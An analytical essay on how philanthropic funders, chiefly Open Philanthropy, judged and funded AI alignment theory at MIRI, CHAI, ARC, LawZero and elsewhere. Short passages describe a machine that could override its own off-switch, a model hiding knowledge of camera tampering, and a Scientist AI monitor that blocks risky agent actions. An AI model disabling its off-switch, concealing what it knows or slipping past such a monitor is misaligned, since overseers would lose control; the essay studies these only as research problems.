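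In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing those concerns. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message seemed to him very similar to MIRI's. The book attracted a great deal of praise, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning machines' values with human ones was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools, so he came to doubt that it mattered much. By early 2015 he had decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had thought harder about the risks than Bostrom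 and some of MIRI's staff.

His evidence was good enough to overturn the old inference and showed that experts had neglected a problem he now thought was real, but it did not show that MIRI's mathematics would help solve it. The two claims are easy to confuse when the same people make both.

Karnofsky concluded that he should be slower to count a lack of endorsements against an argument, and should give more weight to arguments that were getting serious attention among effective altruists. In a summary on Open Philanthropy's website, he described that community as the closest thing the funder had to a natural "peer group". He therefore still used reputation as evidence, but relied more on MIRI's reputation among people much closer to it. He acknowledged that his growing respect for effective altruists had made him more willing to believe their arguments about AI, and that his changes of mind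 had partly caused one another. This risks double counting, because someone can come to trust people for having a good argument and then trust the argument more because those people believe it.

Karnofsky had also become more hopeful about people who reason without feedback. While reading about the history of science, he checked how often famous scientists had been badly wrong outside the fields they were known for, and found fewer cases than he expected. He mentioned Immanuel Kant's work on astronomy and Svante Arrhenius's work on the greenhouse effect as examples of scientists contributing to more than one field. These observations are directly relevant to whether a track record carries over to a new field, but they are weak evidence. Karnofsky kept no good records and gave no count, and biographers have little reason to mention a great chemist's forgettable mistakes about economics.

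### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year. Because few people seemed qualified to judge MIRI's work, Open Philanthropy organised a much more elaborate review than usual for a grant of this size.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to learn what an additional researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work that might involve Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now one of the advisers assessing it. One paper was about how software that checks mathematical proofs could reason about systems like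 itself. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The last of these, on "logical induction", was still unpublished, and MIRI presented it in person.

The funder had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the unpublished result. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda, especially its relevance. Afterwards the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

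This was a serious attempt to get a second opinion that would add evidence. The outside reviewers had no obvious stake in the outcome. The insiders had ties to MIRI, since Dewey had once been a research associate there, but those ties should have made them more sympathetic, which makes their sceptical conclusions more credible.

The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought solutions would be useful but hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, but called this judgement particularly tentative. Some advisers thought versions of the agenda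 could be very valuable.

Reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the paper on proof-checking software, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The funder summarised its advisers' impression of the whole set as comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison covers only the work under review, which the funder had deliberately tilted towards recent recruits, but it was still a harsh verdict on work that MIRI itself had selected.

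### MIRI's response to the reviews

Before the review, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, predicted that readers would be unimpressed unless they had far more time to talk to MIRI's researchers than the process allowed. He estimated an 8% chance that the outside reviewers would think one of the papers was good on its own, and a 20% chance for another. MIRI expected this reaction whether or not it had made substantial progress.

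If that is right, the reviews are almost no evidence about progress, because under the previous section's rule for weighing endorsements, a reaction that is equally likely whether the work is good or bad has a likelihood ratio of 1. This defence removes the reviews as evidence against MIRI's research but supplies no evidence for it, so a funder would be left to trust the researchers' own opinion of their work. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing, and that an institute unable to persuade someone like Dewey after so much effort looked more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

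Soares replied that there had been an honest miscommunication with the funder. He had meant that these particular papers carried little evidence about MIRI's output, and that reviewers would need to discuss technical details with its researchers to see why the papers mattered. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he was doubting only the value of the outside reviews. So he was surprised when the funder gave the advisers' reviews significant weight, and the staff were surprised by his reaction. He blamed himself for communicating poorly. The two sides had misunderstood each other about what the evidence was, despite sharing many assumptions and having talked for years.

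Soares (2016) clarified the disagreement in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One adviser had argued that future AI systems would mostly rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems, so paradoxes about systems reasoning about their own proofs would probably not affect them. Soares agreed about the rules of thumb but replied that if they approximate a way of reasoning that fails even in principle, they will probably fail too. He thought most of the dispute was about two other questions: how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without understanding its reasoning in a principled way, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Reading the papers more carefully would not have settled either question. Soares described choosing what to study as a matter of mathematical intuition, which he found very difficult to convey.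 He hoped that others could judge MIRI's intuitions more objectively once it had a record of solving such problems or failing to.

### Why the funder gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant but recommended $500,000 for one year. It thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would show it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. It expected to give similar sums to strong academic researchers, but stressed that it did not think MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs.

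Much of Open Philanthropy's reasoning had little to do with the research it had reviewed. It hoped the money would bring more technical people into the field and preserve an unusual point of view there, and it wanted to repay MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. MIRI had also helped start or inspire other projects that Open Philanthropy valued, and was about to begin a separate machine learning programme.

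The funder also pointed to MIRI's achievements before it took up theory. Its staff had written in depth about aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. Advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. Its early writing is a better track record than a prize in pure mathematics, because it involved judging which problems would matter. When the funder made its decision, other people had come to take the problem seriously, but events had not yet confirmed MIRI's account of the danger, let alone its approach to the solution.

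Open Philanthropy gave particular attention to Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It suggested that he might be more optimistic because he understood the problem more deeply. That is possible, but people who find a line of research promising are also more likely to spend years thinking about it and to work with those who pursue it. One adviser's case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

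Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and reassess more thoroughly after two. At that point it would probably need to see a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research's relevance, impressive results from the new machine learning programme, or some other new benefit. Without a stronger case for the research, it thought it was unlikely to continue its support beyond two or three years.

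MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant, then the largest it had received, and told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative". It found the criticisms mostly reasonable. But it reported that two of the papers that had impressed reviewers least had led directly to logical induction, which it considered a much more important result. It took this as a reason to be more confident than the reviewers.

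### Dewey's estimate

In July 2017, Dewey published his own view of the research, which MIRI by then called "highly reliable agent design". Unusually for the funder's writings on MIRI, his included probabilities. He estimated about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if it matured while people did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% to account for the chance that other methods would make the research unnecessary, and thought this lower figure should guide funding.

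Dewey knew of no one who had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He would have been more hopeful if such descriptions had helped with existing systems. He was also impressed by the idea of training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and he thought MIRI's research would add little if that worked.

Dewey openly relied on other people's opinions, both for and against MIRI's work. He counted the advisers' low opinion as probably his most important evidence of how AI researchers saw the work. He also thought MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good record of thinking about the risks from AI. Their optimism significantly raised the lowest probability he was willing to give, and he thought it would be a mistake to assign only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. His 10%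 therefore includes some deference to the people asking for the money, which is defensible because they had studied the question longer than almost anyone. But a funder that consulted Dewey and then gave extra credit for MIRI's own confidence would have counted that confidence twice.

Dewey weighed missing endorsements carefully. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's ideas on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Dewey still believed that this work was a significant advance, largely because a very small number of philosophers who had examined it seriously thought so, and he attributed the wider lack of interest to social barriers and poor communication. He considered applying the same explanation to MIRI's other mathematics, but it had much less support there because the people who had examined that work closely were mostly unimpressed.

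Soares answered that early design choices that look trivial can make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws. Dewey asked for examples of failures that the research would prevent. MIRI replied that the link was rarely so direct, but that a better basic understanding of reasoning should help with many failures at once. By then, Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for the research, but had not produced one that persuaded them or captured MIRI's views well.

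Dewey concluded that somebody should fund enough of this work to find out whether it was more important than it seemed. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### Logical induction and the 2017 renewal

A few months later Open Philanthropy increased its support anyway, and the main reason was a favourable review of logical induction.

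Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of its beliefs and so must assign a probability of 1 to any provable statement, however long the proof. Real reasoners don't have time to work out every consequence. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π should presumably assign a 10% probability to its being 5, even though the digit is already fixed.

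One paper in the 2016 review presented a method for assigning probabilities that respect known logical relations, so that the probabilities of statements known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. Another presented a method for learning from patterns, such as the apparently even distribution of π's digits. Soares explained that the simple methods for achieving these two aims turned out to be incompatible, and that attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction.

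The theory treats probabilities as prices. For example, a share might pay $1 if a certain digit of π is a 5 and nothing if it isn't. If the reasoner prices such shares at 20 cents for digit after digit, a trader can sell one each time, pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, and gain an average of 10 cents per share. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, as long as a computer can calculate the trader's strategy reasonably quickly. Its price in this example must therefore settle near 10 cents. MIRI's researchers proved that a program could in principle assign prices this way, although the program is much too slow for practical use.

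In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

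Open Philanthropy could not confidently evaluate the mathematics itself, so it trusted a reviewer, partly because an adviser did. The reviewer had a record in machine learning, where experiments quickly expose bad ideas, and knew enough mathematics to follow the proofs. These are good reasons to trust the reviewer on whether logical induction was a substantial achievement. They are weaker reasons to trust the reviewer on whether it would make future AI safer, because a career in machine learning gives little practice at judging that. Still, a machine learning researcher would know how far current systems were from MIRI's ideal reasoners, and the reviewer was impressed despite that gap.

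A funder could rightly be encouraged by one enthusiastic review and remain doubtful overall. Suppose a strong reviewer would be enthusiastic about 20% of valuable agendas and 5% of worthless ones. An enthusiastic review would then multiply the odds that an agenda is valuable by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each unenthusiastic review would multiply them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Twelve unenthusiastic reviews would cut the odds to about 13% of their starting value, and a thirteenth, enthusiastic one would bring them back to only about half. This example is too pessimistic about MIRI, because the earlier reviewers mostly read different papers and liked some of what they read.

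Open Philanthropy described the review as a significant update but added that "the balance of our technical advisors' opinions and arguments still leaves us skeptical" about the value of MIRI's research. It said, however, that it now had a much more robust case for thinking the research had a non-trivial chance of being extremely valuable. It also said that it would not make a comparable grant to just any laboratory because of one such review, and that MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values and history counted too.

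The size of the grant is harder to explain by the review alone. Annual support rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million, close to the $1.5 million that the funder had rejected a year earlier because of its doubts about the research. One reason, unrelated to MIRI's merits, was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. A non-trivial chance of enormous value is also a very easy standard to meet, and once a funder adopts it, only extremely discouraging further evidence about the research would affect the decision.

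### Grants set by a committee

Open Philanthropy set the next two grants through a different process. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who decided how much to give several of the funder's largest effective altruist grantees. Members read material from these organisations and discussed them, then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget, including whether to save some for later. The funder averaged their proposals to set the grants.

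| Year | Grant to MIRI | How Open Philanthropy arrived at the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Staff chose a sum meant to signal partial support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Staff aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Average of committee members' proposals |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Average of committee members' proposals |

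The committee decided the amounts for about 71% of the money in these four grants. Open Philanthropy (2019) explained the 2019 grant, a supplement to the 2017 one, by saying only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before and that the committee's combined judgements had determined the final amount. It gave the same explanation in 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

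Averaging can help a hits-based funder because it gives weight to one member's enthusiasm. If four members propose $1 million for a grantee and a fifth proposes $6 million, the average is $2 million, whereas a majority vote would give the fifth member no influence. The funder chose the method partly to preserve individual judgement, and it hoped that a group would be less idiosyncratic than a single officer. But an average does not show whether the members agreed for different reasons or had all relied on the same few people. It also combines opinions about a grantee's theorems with opinions about its management, its need for money and its value to the wider community, so the final figure alone does not show what the committee thought of agent foundations.

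Open Philanthropy said that it found it hard to understand each grantee's strengths and impact well enough, and that it did not think it was vetting them as much as it ideally would. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. The only detailed verdict it had published on MIRI's research was the sceptical one from 2016, but a donor who saw millions of dollars going to MIRI might reasonably have supposed that Open Philanthropy's experts had come to believe in the research.

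The later grants are hard to judge against the conditions set in 2016. Logical induction was an impressive result, but it was stronger evidence of progress than of relevance. Neither later announcement described a new case for relevance, impressive results in machine learning, or the thorough reassessment that the funder had expected to make after two years. The original wording was loose enough that some other new benefit would have been sufficient, and the committee may have discussed one in private. If so, donors could not learn what it was. MIRI's research also became harder to inspect after the institute announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new results private by default.

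The growth in funding could still have been reasonable, since Open Philanthropy had more money committed to AI safety by 2020 and MIRI had plans to expand. But an outsider cannot connect the rise from $500,000 a year to several million with any improvement in the published evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two teams of staff.

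### What happened to the research

In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI reported that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, meaning its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time. Later that year it disbanded its agent foundations team.

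Most of this history is weak evidence that the sceptical reviewers of 2016 were right. The programme that MIRI gave up in 2020 was largely separate from the papers those reviewers had assessed. The change of strategy in 2024 reflected the leaders' pessimism about the whole field and how much time it had left, and it would have made sense to them even if they still thought agent foundations was the best research available. The leaders' judgement of the research's relevance was also in dispute, so someone who distrusted their earlier confidence in it has no obvious reason to trust their later doubts completely.

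Even a clear failure would be little evidence that the bet was a mistake, since a hits-based funder expects most such bets to fail. If one person gave the research a 10% chance of success, as Dewey did, and another gave it 30%, failure would multiply the odds in favour of the 10% estimate by only about 1.3 (0.9/0.7).

Hindsight is more useful for judging the advisers' prediction that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Developers have since built their most capable systems with deep learning, and that scenario looks much more likely than it did in 2016. This makes the advisers' low estimate of the work's relevance more credible, though it doesn't prove that a theory of ideal reasoning will be useless for understanding such systems. MIRI's early warnings about alignment also look more credible, since many leading researchers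 and companies now treat the problem as serious. MIRI may have been right about the danger but chosen an unhelpful way to study it.

Some researchers still defend that choice. Altair's case for agent foundations, published the year after MIRI closed its team, relies on the claim that powerful agents will differ from current AI models in the respects that matter. If he is right, the success of deep learning so far and MIRI's decision to stop funding the theory are both little evidence about whether it will be needed. A funder who doubted the agenda in 2016 and a theorist who believed in it could both review the next eight years and find nothing that required them to change their minds.

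## Other alignment theory funded on the strength of its leaders

MIRI's leaders earned their reputations mostly in the field they were asking Open Philanthropy to fund, while some other leaders of alignment theory were already known for work elsewhere. Stuart Russell had co-written a leading textbook on AI, Yoshua Bengio had pioneered deep learning, and Paul Christiano had helped to develop a way of training language models. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, was known for what he posted online. Funders backed all four but didn't always publish their reasons, and the published reasons vary in how much they depend on the person rather than the plan.

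### Russell and a new academic center

Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Russell. This was about eleven times what it gave MIRI that year.

CHAI's central idea, according to *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), is to train machines to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on the machines' initial programming. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and the machine learns behaviour that earns it. The main difficulty with the inverse method is that people make mistakes, so an odd choice may reflect an unusual preference or an error.

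CHAI has also modelled machines that can override their own off-switch, according to Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty about human wishes might help. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the user decide, and the user stops only the bad action, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain of what the user wants, and it weakens if the user often decides badly. The example doesn't show that developers can train a powerful system to keep the right kind of uncertainty.

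Open Philanthropy listed topics the center "may" study but did not argue that the work would succeed. The reasons it gave mostly concerned the growth of the field. A center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, give those already interested more time for it, and establish the subject within mainstream computer science. Open Philanthropy had also been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and had the impression that they very often funded academic centers.

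The funder said Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and described him as an effective communicator with a good reputation. The grant therefore relied heavily on him, but mainly on his ability to attract students and make the subject respectable. His famous textbook is good evidence of that ability but weaker evidence that inferring people's goals from their behaviour will make advanced AI safe, although he had worked on the method since the late 1990s.

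The funder's forecast for the grant was also about the center's reputation. Staff gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one relevant technical adviser would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. CHAI could have met both conditions without making any progress on the theory.

Open Philanthropy continued its support. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2019) records a $200,000 supplement for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and Good Ventures (2021) lists a five-year renewal of $11,955,246 to expand research and student training. Together with the earlier grant, these total about $17.7 million.

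The best evidence of what the grant achieved is the people CHAI trained. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, the fund manager Evan Hubinger praised CHAI's ability to produce good alignment researchers and named four, including Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Shah as a co-author of several safety papers from Google DeepMind. The grant looks successful as a bet on building a field, but the careers of CHAI's graduates are much weaker evidence of whether its theory will hold for machines more capable than the people they observe.

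### Christiano and a changing agenda

Open Philanthropy published far less about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 for general support in March 2022 and added $1.25 million over two years that November. The announcements describe ARC's aim of finding alignment techniques that industry could adopt immediately and extend to future systems, but they give no reasons for thinking that Christiano or his plan would succeed.

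ARC had also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said it would set the money aside for the exchange's customers and creditors, and that other supporters were happy to cover the shortfall.

Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons that it didn't publish. Christiano was one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, so Open Philanthropy's staff had seen his judgement first-hand, which is the kind of test Karnofsky trusted most. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the funder gave that experience.

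Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. So he had worked on alignment before, but on a method that others could try on real models.

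There is also some evidence of Christiano's foresight. In a 2016 essay, written before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, he said that a large neural network combined with simple mechanisms for memory and attention might reach human-level thinking. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers the essay a good description of AI ten years later. Such a record bears on relevance, but he is judging his own forecast, and he concedes that the essay gave too little weight to scientific understanding.

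ARC's first problem was "eliciting latent knowledge". *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates it with a model trained to predict a bank's camera footage. If a burglar tampers with the camera so that the footage looks normal, the model may correctly predict that footage while internally representing the burglary. ARC wanted a way to extract that information from the model. The visitor thought the problem made sense as philosophy but had trouble thinking of experiments to run on existing models.

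ARC has since turned to estimating what a neural network will do by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Testing a network on random inputs can miss rare failures. If it fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random trials will miss the failure 99.9% of the time. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method of analysing the weights does at least as well on average as random trials using the same amount of computation.

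A single artificial neuron shows how such a method can work. A common type passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and anyone can calculate this without testing any inputs. ARC's algorithm similarly carries a statistical description of the signals through the network, one layer at a time.

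In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC reports that the algorithm's estimates significantly outperform random sampling for networks with wide layers and random weights. ARC had published the basic algorithm in 2022, but found the details that made it accurate only after it set out to beat random sampling. The organisers of a public contest on the problem acknowledge on the platform AIcrowd that the method breaks down as networks get deeper.

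Random weights are also a severe restriction, because an untrained network has no learned behaviour to align. ARC had earlier tested related methods on small language models, as its researcher Jacob Hilton described in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Moving to simpler networks made success easier to measure but took the work further from the systems that matter. ARC acknowledges that its theoretical approach may miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models, but accepts this because it can consider many ideas quickly.

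In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher acknowledges the remaining gaps in the agenda. ARC needs a way to identify the structure that training adds to a network and use it to improve the estimates, but it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He writes that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". He also can't explain how ARC would detect a model that performs well for the wrong reasons, and doubts that any of his colleagues could. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

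Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026 and published his own probability estimates for its research. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that explaining a network's behaviour is about as tractable as training it. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He also expects its work over the next few years to lower the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC reduced the risk only by achieving those goals, these last two estimates would imply that success removes about a fifth of the risk (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02).

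He adds that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. In a reply to readers, he says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that he would give up on a method that scales worse than training does. As a harder test, he says that a good explanation of a chess program should predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games takes.

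The contest is another test of ARC's approach. Entrants write a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron. A computer scores the final layer's estimates against a very large number of actual runs, and the organisers will rank the finalists on networks nobody has seen. Entrants may use random sampling, so the contest could show that sampling works better than ARC's approach. According to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the last phase closed to submissions on October 17, 2026. It allowed roughly enough computation to run each network 65,000 times. It also used wider and shallower networks than the previous phase, which brought the contest closer to the case ARC could already handle.

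The matching sampling principle was about a year old when the ARC researcher wrote his account, so Open Philanthropy could not have assessed it in 2022. Open Philanthropy was in effect paying for Christiano's judgement, including about when to change direction. ARC's new agenda is easier to test than its first, which is some evidence that his judgement was good, although most of the available tests measure the agenda's progress rather than its relevance.

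### Bengio and the nonagentic scientist

Bengio has the strongest reputation of the four. Desmarais (2025) describes him as one of the world's most cited AI researchers and a winner of the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, after raising $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). LawZero then had 15 staff, and Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

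The $30 million is a combined figure, so it doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy gave. LawZero also named Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as early donors, but its list doesn't include their reasons for giving. LawZero (2025) gave a clearer purpose for a later grant, saying that the Gates Foundation was supporting its work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, and that the research could also help with scientific work such as drug discovery. A donor could value those benefits while doubting the larger plan.

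That plan is to build a "Scientist AI", which would learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully without pursuing goals of its own. It resembles the tool that Karnofsky recommended to MIRI's predecessor in 2012. LawZero also promised that Scientist AI would be useful if other companies built agents anyway, because it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action is harmful and block the action if the probability exceeded a threshold.

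How safe this would be depends on the threshold and on the system's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match the frequency of harm. Suppose the threshold is 1% and an agent proposes 1,000 actions that each have a 0.5% chance of causing harm. A perfectly calibrated system would let them all through, and about five would cause harm. If the true chance were 5% and the system still estimated 0.5%, about 50 would cause harm. Developers can check calibration on common, minor harms, which provide plenty of examples, but not on unprecedented disasters, which LawZero's donors presumably fear most.

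Bengio pioneered deep learning, so he should be a good judge of whether a neural network can learn to estimate probabilities in a new way. But deep learning researchers could tell from test scores whether their systems had improved, and those scores measured capability. That work provides much less practice in judging whether a predictor would remain honest and useful when supervising an agent as capable as itself.

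By January 2026, LawZero had appointed a high-profile board, and Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks. He said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year. His opinion is worth considering because he had been publicly pessimistic, but he is assessing his own work.

### Tenure for an independent theorist

Wentworth's grants were far smaller, but their funder explained them much more fully. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which often supports individuals, gave him $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction. The money supported *Abstraction 2020*, a series of posts. In 2021 the fund gave him another $35,000 to develop tools for testing what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis.

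An abstraction in this sense is a short summary that keeps what matters at a distance. A cup of tea contains a vast number of molecules, but someone who wants to predict how it will warm the room needs little more than its temperature and volume. If X is the full state of the tea, Y is something far away and f(X) is the summary, then

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

The hypothesis is that some summaries of the world are so useful that very different minds will settle on the same ones. If so, a trained AI might already use concepts close to human ones, and Wentworth had argued that this gave some chance of alignment "by default". However, human values may be a much less natural category than temperature, and a machine could have the right concept of human values without caring about them.

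In the 2021 report, Hubinger wrote that he found this work very exciting and thought it would help people understand how models work internally, though he did not expect it to change his views on alignment by default very much. He would have supported Wentworth even if the project had not excited him, because he thought researchers who had done good work deserved "a sort of tenure" that left them free to pursue ideas others doubted. Four of the fund's six managers gave the grant the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one did not score it.

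Wentworth had earned this trust through work on the subject he proposed to study, so the fund did not have to assume that his ability would carry over from another subject. The quality of that work was uncertain, however. University tenure usually follows years of outside review, whereas Hubinger relied on posts he had read and liked, and on the opinions of two other admirers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. He argued that MIRI researchers were a good group to ask about agent foundations. That is reasonable for judging the mathematics, but they had chosen to work in that field, so they were likely to think it relevant. Hubinger also worked at MIRI, and agreement among three colleagues is much weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

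In the same report, Hubinger extended the idea of tenure to a researcher's collaborator. He recommended $3,273 for David Reber to build on a theory by another researcher, Michael Cohen, although he suspected that its guarantees would fail when applied to deep learning. He thought Cohen's record justified supporting Cohen's work even when it seemed unconvincing, and that the same reasoning applied to Reber because the two would work together. His other reasons included the small sum and what Reber would learn.

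The fund treated a record from a neighbouring field more cautiously. It gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year's work on alignment after he finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing. Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant, noted that Shimi's earlier work had only six citations, though one paper had appeared at a leading conference. Gleave didn't know the field well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mainly on the small amount Shimi had recently written about AI.

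Wentworth published at least part of the theory he had promised. By May 2022, he had a broader plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, which he explained in the AXRP podcast episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for some of the podcast's production in the same round as his second grant. A series of original posts and a research plan that others wanted to discuss seem a reasonable return on $65,000, though the fund's own circle was best placed to appreciate them.

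### Baker's laboratory as a comparison

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which Coefficient Giving names as a hit, differs from all four cases. When the funder made the first of several large grants in 2017, Baker wanted to use machine learning in his own field, protein design. The approach was still unproven there, and he had struggled to find sustained funding for it. His laboratory later built ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, AI tools that protein designers now rely on, and he won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

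The method was risky, but laboratory experiments could show whether it worked. RFdiffusion proposes a protein's shape, and ProteinMPNN chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. Researchers can then make the protein and measure whether it folds as planned or attaches to its target. If machine learning had been useless for this, failed experiments would have shown it fairly soon, whatever Baker's reputation. Researchers had tested his earlier designs with the same kind of experiment, so outsiders could judge both his record and his new plan by evidence they could accept.

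Coefficient Giving selected this example because it turned out well. Baker was eminent before the grants, so the Nobel Prize presumably rewards some work that they did not pay for, and he might have found other funding later. It is therefore unclear how much credit the funder deserves, but nobody seriously doubts that Baker's tools work. It is still an open question whether any of the theories described above work.

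A few hand-picked cases can't show how often such grants succeed. The four theorists are unusually prominent, and Baker is included because he succeeded. Even four grants picked at random would reveal little, since a hits-based funder expects to see more than four failures in a row.

| Leader and grantee | Distance from earlier work | How far others can check the results | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
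| Russell, CHAI | Short to moderate: general AI, including earlier work on inferring goals | Easy for researchers trained, hard for the theory's value to advanced AI | Renewed funding and several well-regarded researchers |
| Christiano, ARC | Moderate: from testable alignment methods to theory | Good for estimates on simple networks, poor for relevance | Better estimates than sampling for wide random networks, but no full explanation of even the simplest trained ones |
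| Bengio, LawZero | Moderate: from making AI capable to making it safe | Good for common harms, poor for unprecedented ones | By January 2026, a new board, more funders and a more optimistic founder |
| Wentworth, independent | Very short: the same theory | Possible for the mathematics, poor for relevance to alignment | A series of posts and, by 2022, a broader research plan |
| Baker, protein design | Short: the same subject with new methods | Good: laboratories can make and test the proteins | Widely used design tools and a Nobel Prize |

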